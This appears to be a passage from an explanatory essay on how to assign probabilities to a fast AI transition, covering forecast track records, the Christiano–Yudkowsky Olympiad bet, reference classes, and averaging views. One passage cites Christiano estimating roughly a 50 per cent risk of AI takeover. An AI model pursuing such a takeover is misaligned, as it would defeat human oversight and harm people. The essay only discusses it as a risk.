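People disagree about how accurate a forecast was even after the fact. In April 2026 the group judged that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, and that AI's help to researchers was, by the group's own estimate, only 17 per cent of what the group had predicted. By November the group thought AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's usefulness rose extraordinarily quickly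 in those months or at least one of the estimates was poor.

Short-term forecasts have a mixed record. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on test scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were further off. The median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33 per cent on one set of the test's questions.

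### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. If their forecasts followed from their general views, someone who had considered those views equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. When they agreed on the bet in 2022, Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from about 30 to 50 per cent.

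The result shows that AI improved at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because AI had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024. A single bet also can't show how good either person is at forecasting, and neither had predicted the result with any confidence.

### Why the probabilities are hard to assign

Probabilities are hard to assign partly because people define the event differently. Ord counts AI that improves AI as recursive self-improvement even if the gains soon fizzle out. Interviewers who asked 25 AI researchers about an "intelligence explosion" defined it as a self-sustaining process with exponential growth in capabilities. Patel's summary of Erdil and Kokotajlo's debate uses the same term for AI that surpasses every expert before 2029. One person could give these three events probabilities of, say, 95, 40 and 15 per cent without contradiction.

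A common way to estimate the chance of an unfamiliar event is to count how often similar events have happened, but people disagree about which events are similar. Economists compare AI with electricity and computers, Hanson with the arrival of farming and industry, and Christiano with AI's recent progress in mathematics. A simple rule for small samples shows how much the choice matters. If k out of n past cases were abrupt, the rule estimates the chance that the next one will be as

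(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The table applies the rule to these three groups, with a rough judgement about which cases were abrupt.

| Comparison | Cases | Abrupt cases | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New modes of economic growth | 2 (farming, industry) | 1 | 50% | 9–91% |
| Technologies with many uses | 3 (electricity, cars, personal computers) | 0 | 20% | 1–60% |
| Research fields that AI has transformed | 1 (mathematics) | 1 | 67% | 16–99% |

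The estimates run from 20 to 67 per cent, and the ranges are so wide that the cases rule out very little. "Abrupt" also means something different in each row. Farming took over abruptly only relative to its own doubling time. In Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano discusses a related question, the risk of an AI takeover. He says there is no quantitative model or reference class to provide the number, so any figure is a subjective opinion, including his own estimate of roughly 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

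Most formal models rely on the same growth equation and overlapping data, which makes them less helpful. The November forecasts also share evidence, since METR's report was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project and prompted many others to reconsider. Five forecasters who move in the same direction after reading one report provide little more evidence than the report itself. If METR's estimate is too high, they will probably all be wrong.

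Some of the best evidence is also secret, including much of what METR saw at Anthropic, and this problem may get worse. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reasons given for keeping the models internal were that a release would help competitors and use up scarce chips.

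Field and colleagues also found that researchers at leading AI companies took an explosion more seriously than academics did. Company researchers may know something that outsiders don't, or people who expect an explosion may be more likely to join those companies. Outsiders can't easily tell which without access to the companies' internal evidence. They can't tell from the sample either, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some participants had recommended others.

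Finally, people can change the outcome. Many forecasts of a very early transition assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Suppose a fast transition has a 50 per cent chance without a slowdown and a 5 per cent chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 40 per cent. The overall probability is then 32 per cent. Two people could agree about the technology and still give very different probabilities because one thinks governments are more likely to slow development. Forecasts can also affect what happens. If companies slow down because a forecast alarmed them, the lack of a fast transition would not show that the forecast probability was too high.

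### Averaging several views

One response to disagreement is to give each view a weight and take the average. Suppose there are three views. The first is that AI research will accelerate strongly and the rest of technology will soon follow. The second is that shortages of chips and experiments hold research back. The third is that slow-changing organisations and physical work limit everything.

| View | Chance of a fast transition | Weights of the first person | Weights of the second person |
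|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback loop | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Shortage of chips and experiments | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Slow organisations and physical work | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Weighted average | – | 34% | 21% |

The first person's answer is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 34 per cent, and the second person's is 21 per cent. They agree about what each view implies and differ only in how much they trust each one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first view. If w is the weight on that view and the other two keep the same proportions, the average is 8 + 52w per cent. More careful work on the second and third views would therefore hardly change the answer.

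The result also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters take a geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives confident views more influence. The two answers then fall to about 26 and 15 per cent. An ordinary average makes sense if exactly one of the views is true and each is weighted by its chance of being true. Averaging the odds may work better if the views are judgements from different people who have partly different evidence.

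The average can also change quickly for good reasons. If new evidence is twice as likely on the first view as on either of the others, the second person should raise their weight on that view from 25 to 40 per cent, which raises the average from 21 to about 29 per cent. If they then hear the same evidence from three commentators, they should still count it only once.

### A range or a single number

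Some philosophers and statisticians think that people with weak evidence should give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Nothing in the illustration shows that 50 per cent is a better weight for the first view than 25 per cent, and reporting "21 to 34 per cent" instead of 27 per cent makes that uncertainty clear. A single number also doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. A person may give 50 per cent both to a fair coin landing heads and to the next economic transition being abrupt. Three heads in a row should hardly change the first probability, but a single new case should noticeably change the second.

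The usual reply is that people have to act. Suppose preparations cost 5 units and would prevent a loss of 50 if the transition were fast. They are worth making if the chance of a fast transition is above 10 per cent, so every probability in the range justifies them and nobody needs a more exact figure. If they cost 15 units, the chance has to be above 30 per cent, and the range doesn't settle whether to make them. A cautious planner might choose the option with the better worst case, which here means making the preparations, but that is exactly what someone with a probability of 34 per cent would do.

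The philosopher Adam Elga gives another argument for using a single probability instead of a range. Suppose someone's range for a fast transition is 30 to 70 per cent. One bet wins £15 if the transition is fast and loses £10 if it isn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so the person may turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of £5. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. This answer works if the person knows about the second bet when offered the first.

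The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. A government setting a budget needs a number, or a rule that amounts to one, but it can first work out what it would decide at 21 and at 34 per cent. If the decision is the same, arguing about the exact number is a waste of time. thezvi applies similar reasoning to dates, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than there would be if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer.
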